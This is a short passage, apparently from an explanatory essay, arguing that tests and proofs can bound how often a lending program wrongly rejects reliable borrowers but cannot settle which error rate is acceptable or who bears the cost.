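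People also have to decide which risks are acceptable. A test can show that a lending program rejects 4 percent of reliable borrowers, and a proof can show that it never rejects more than 5 percent. Neither result determines whether 5 percent is too many or who should bear the consequences of a mistake.
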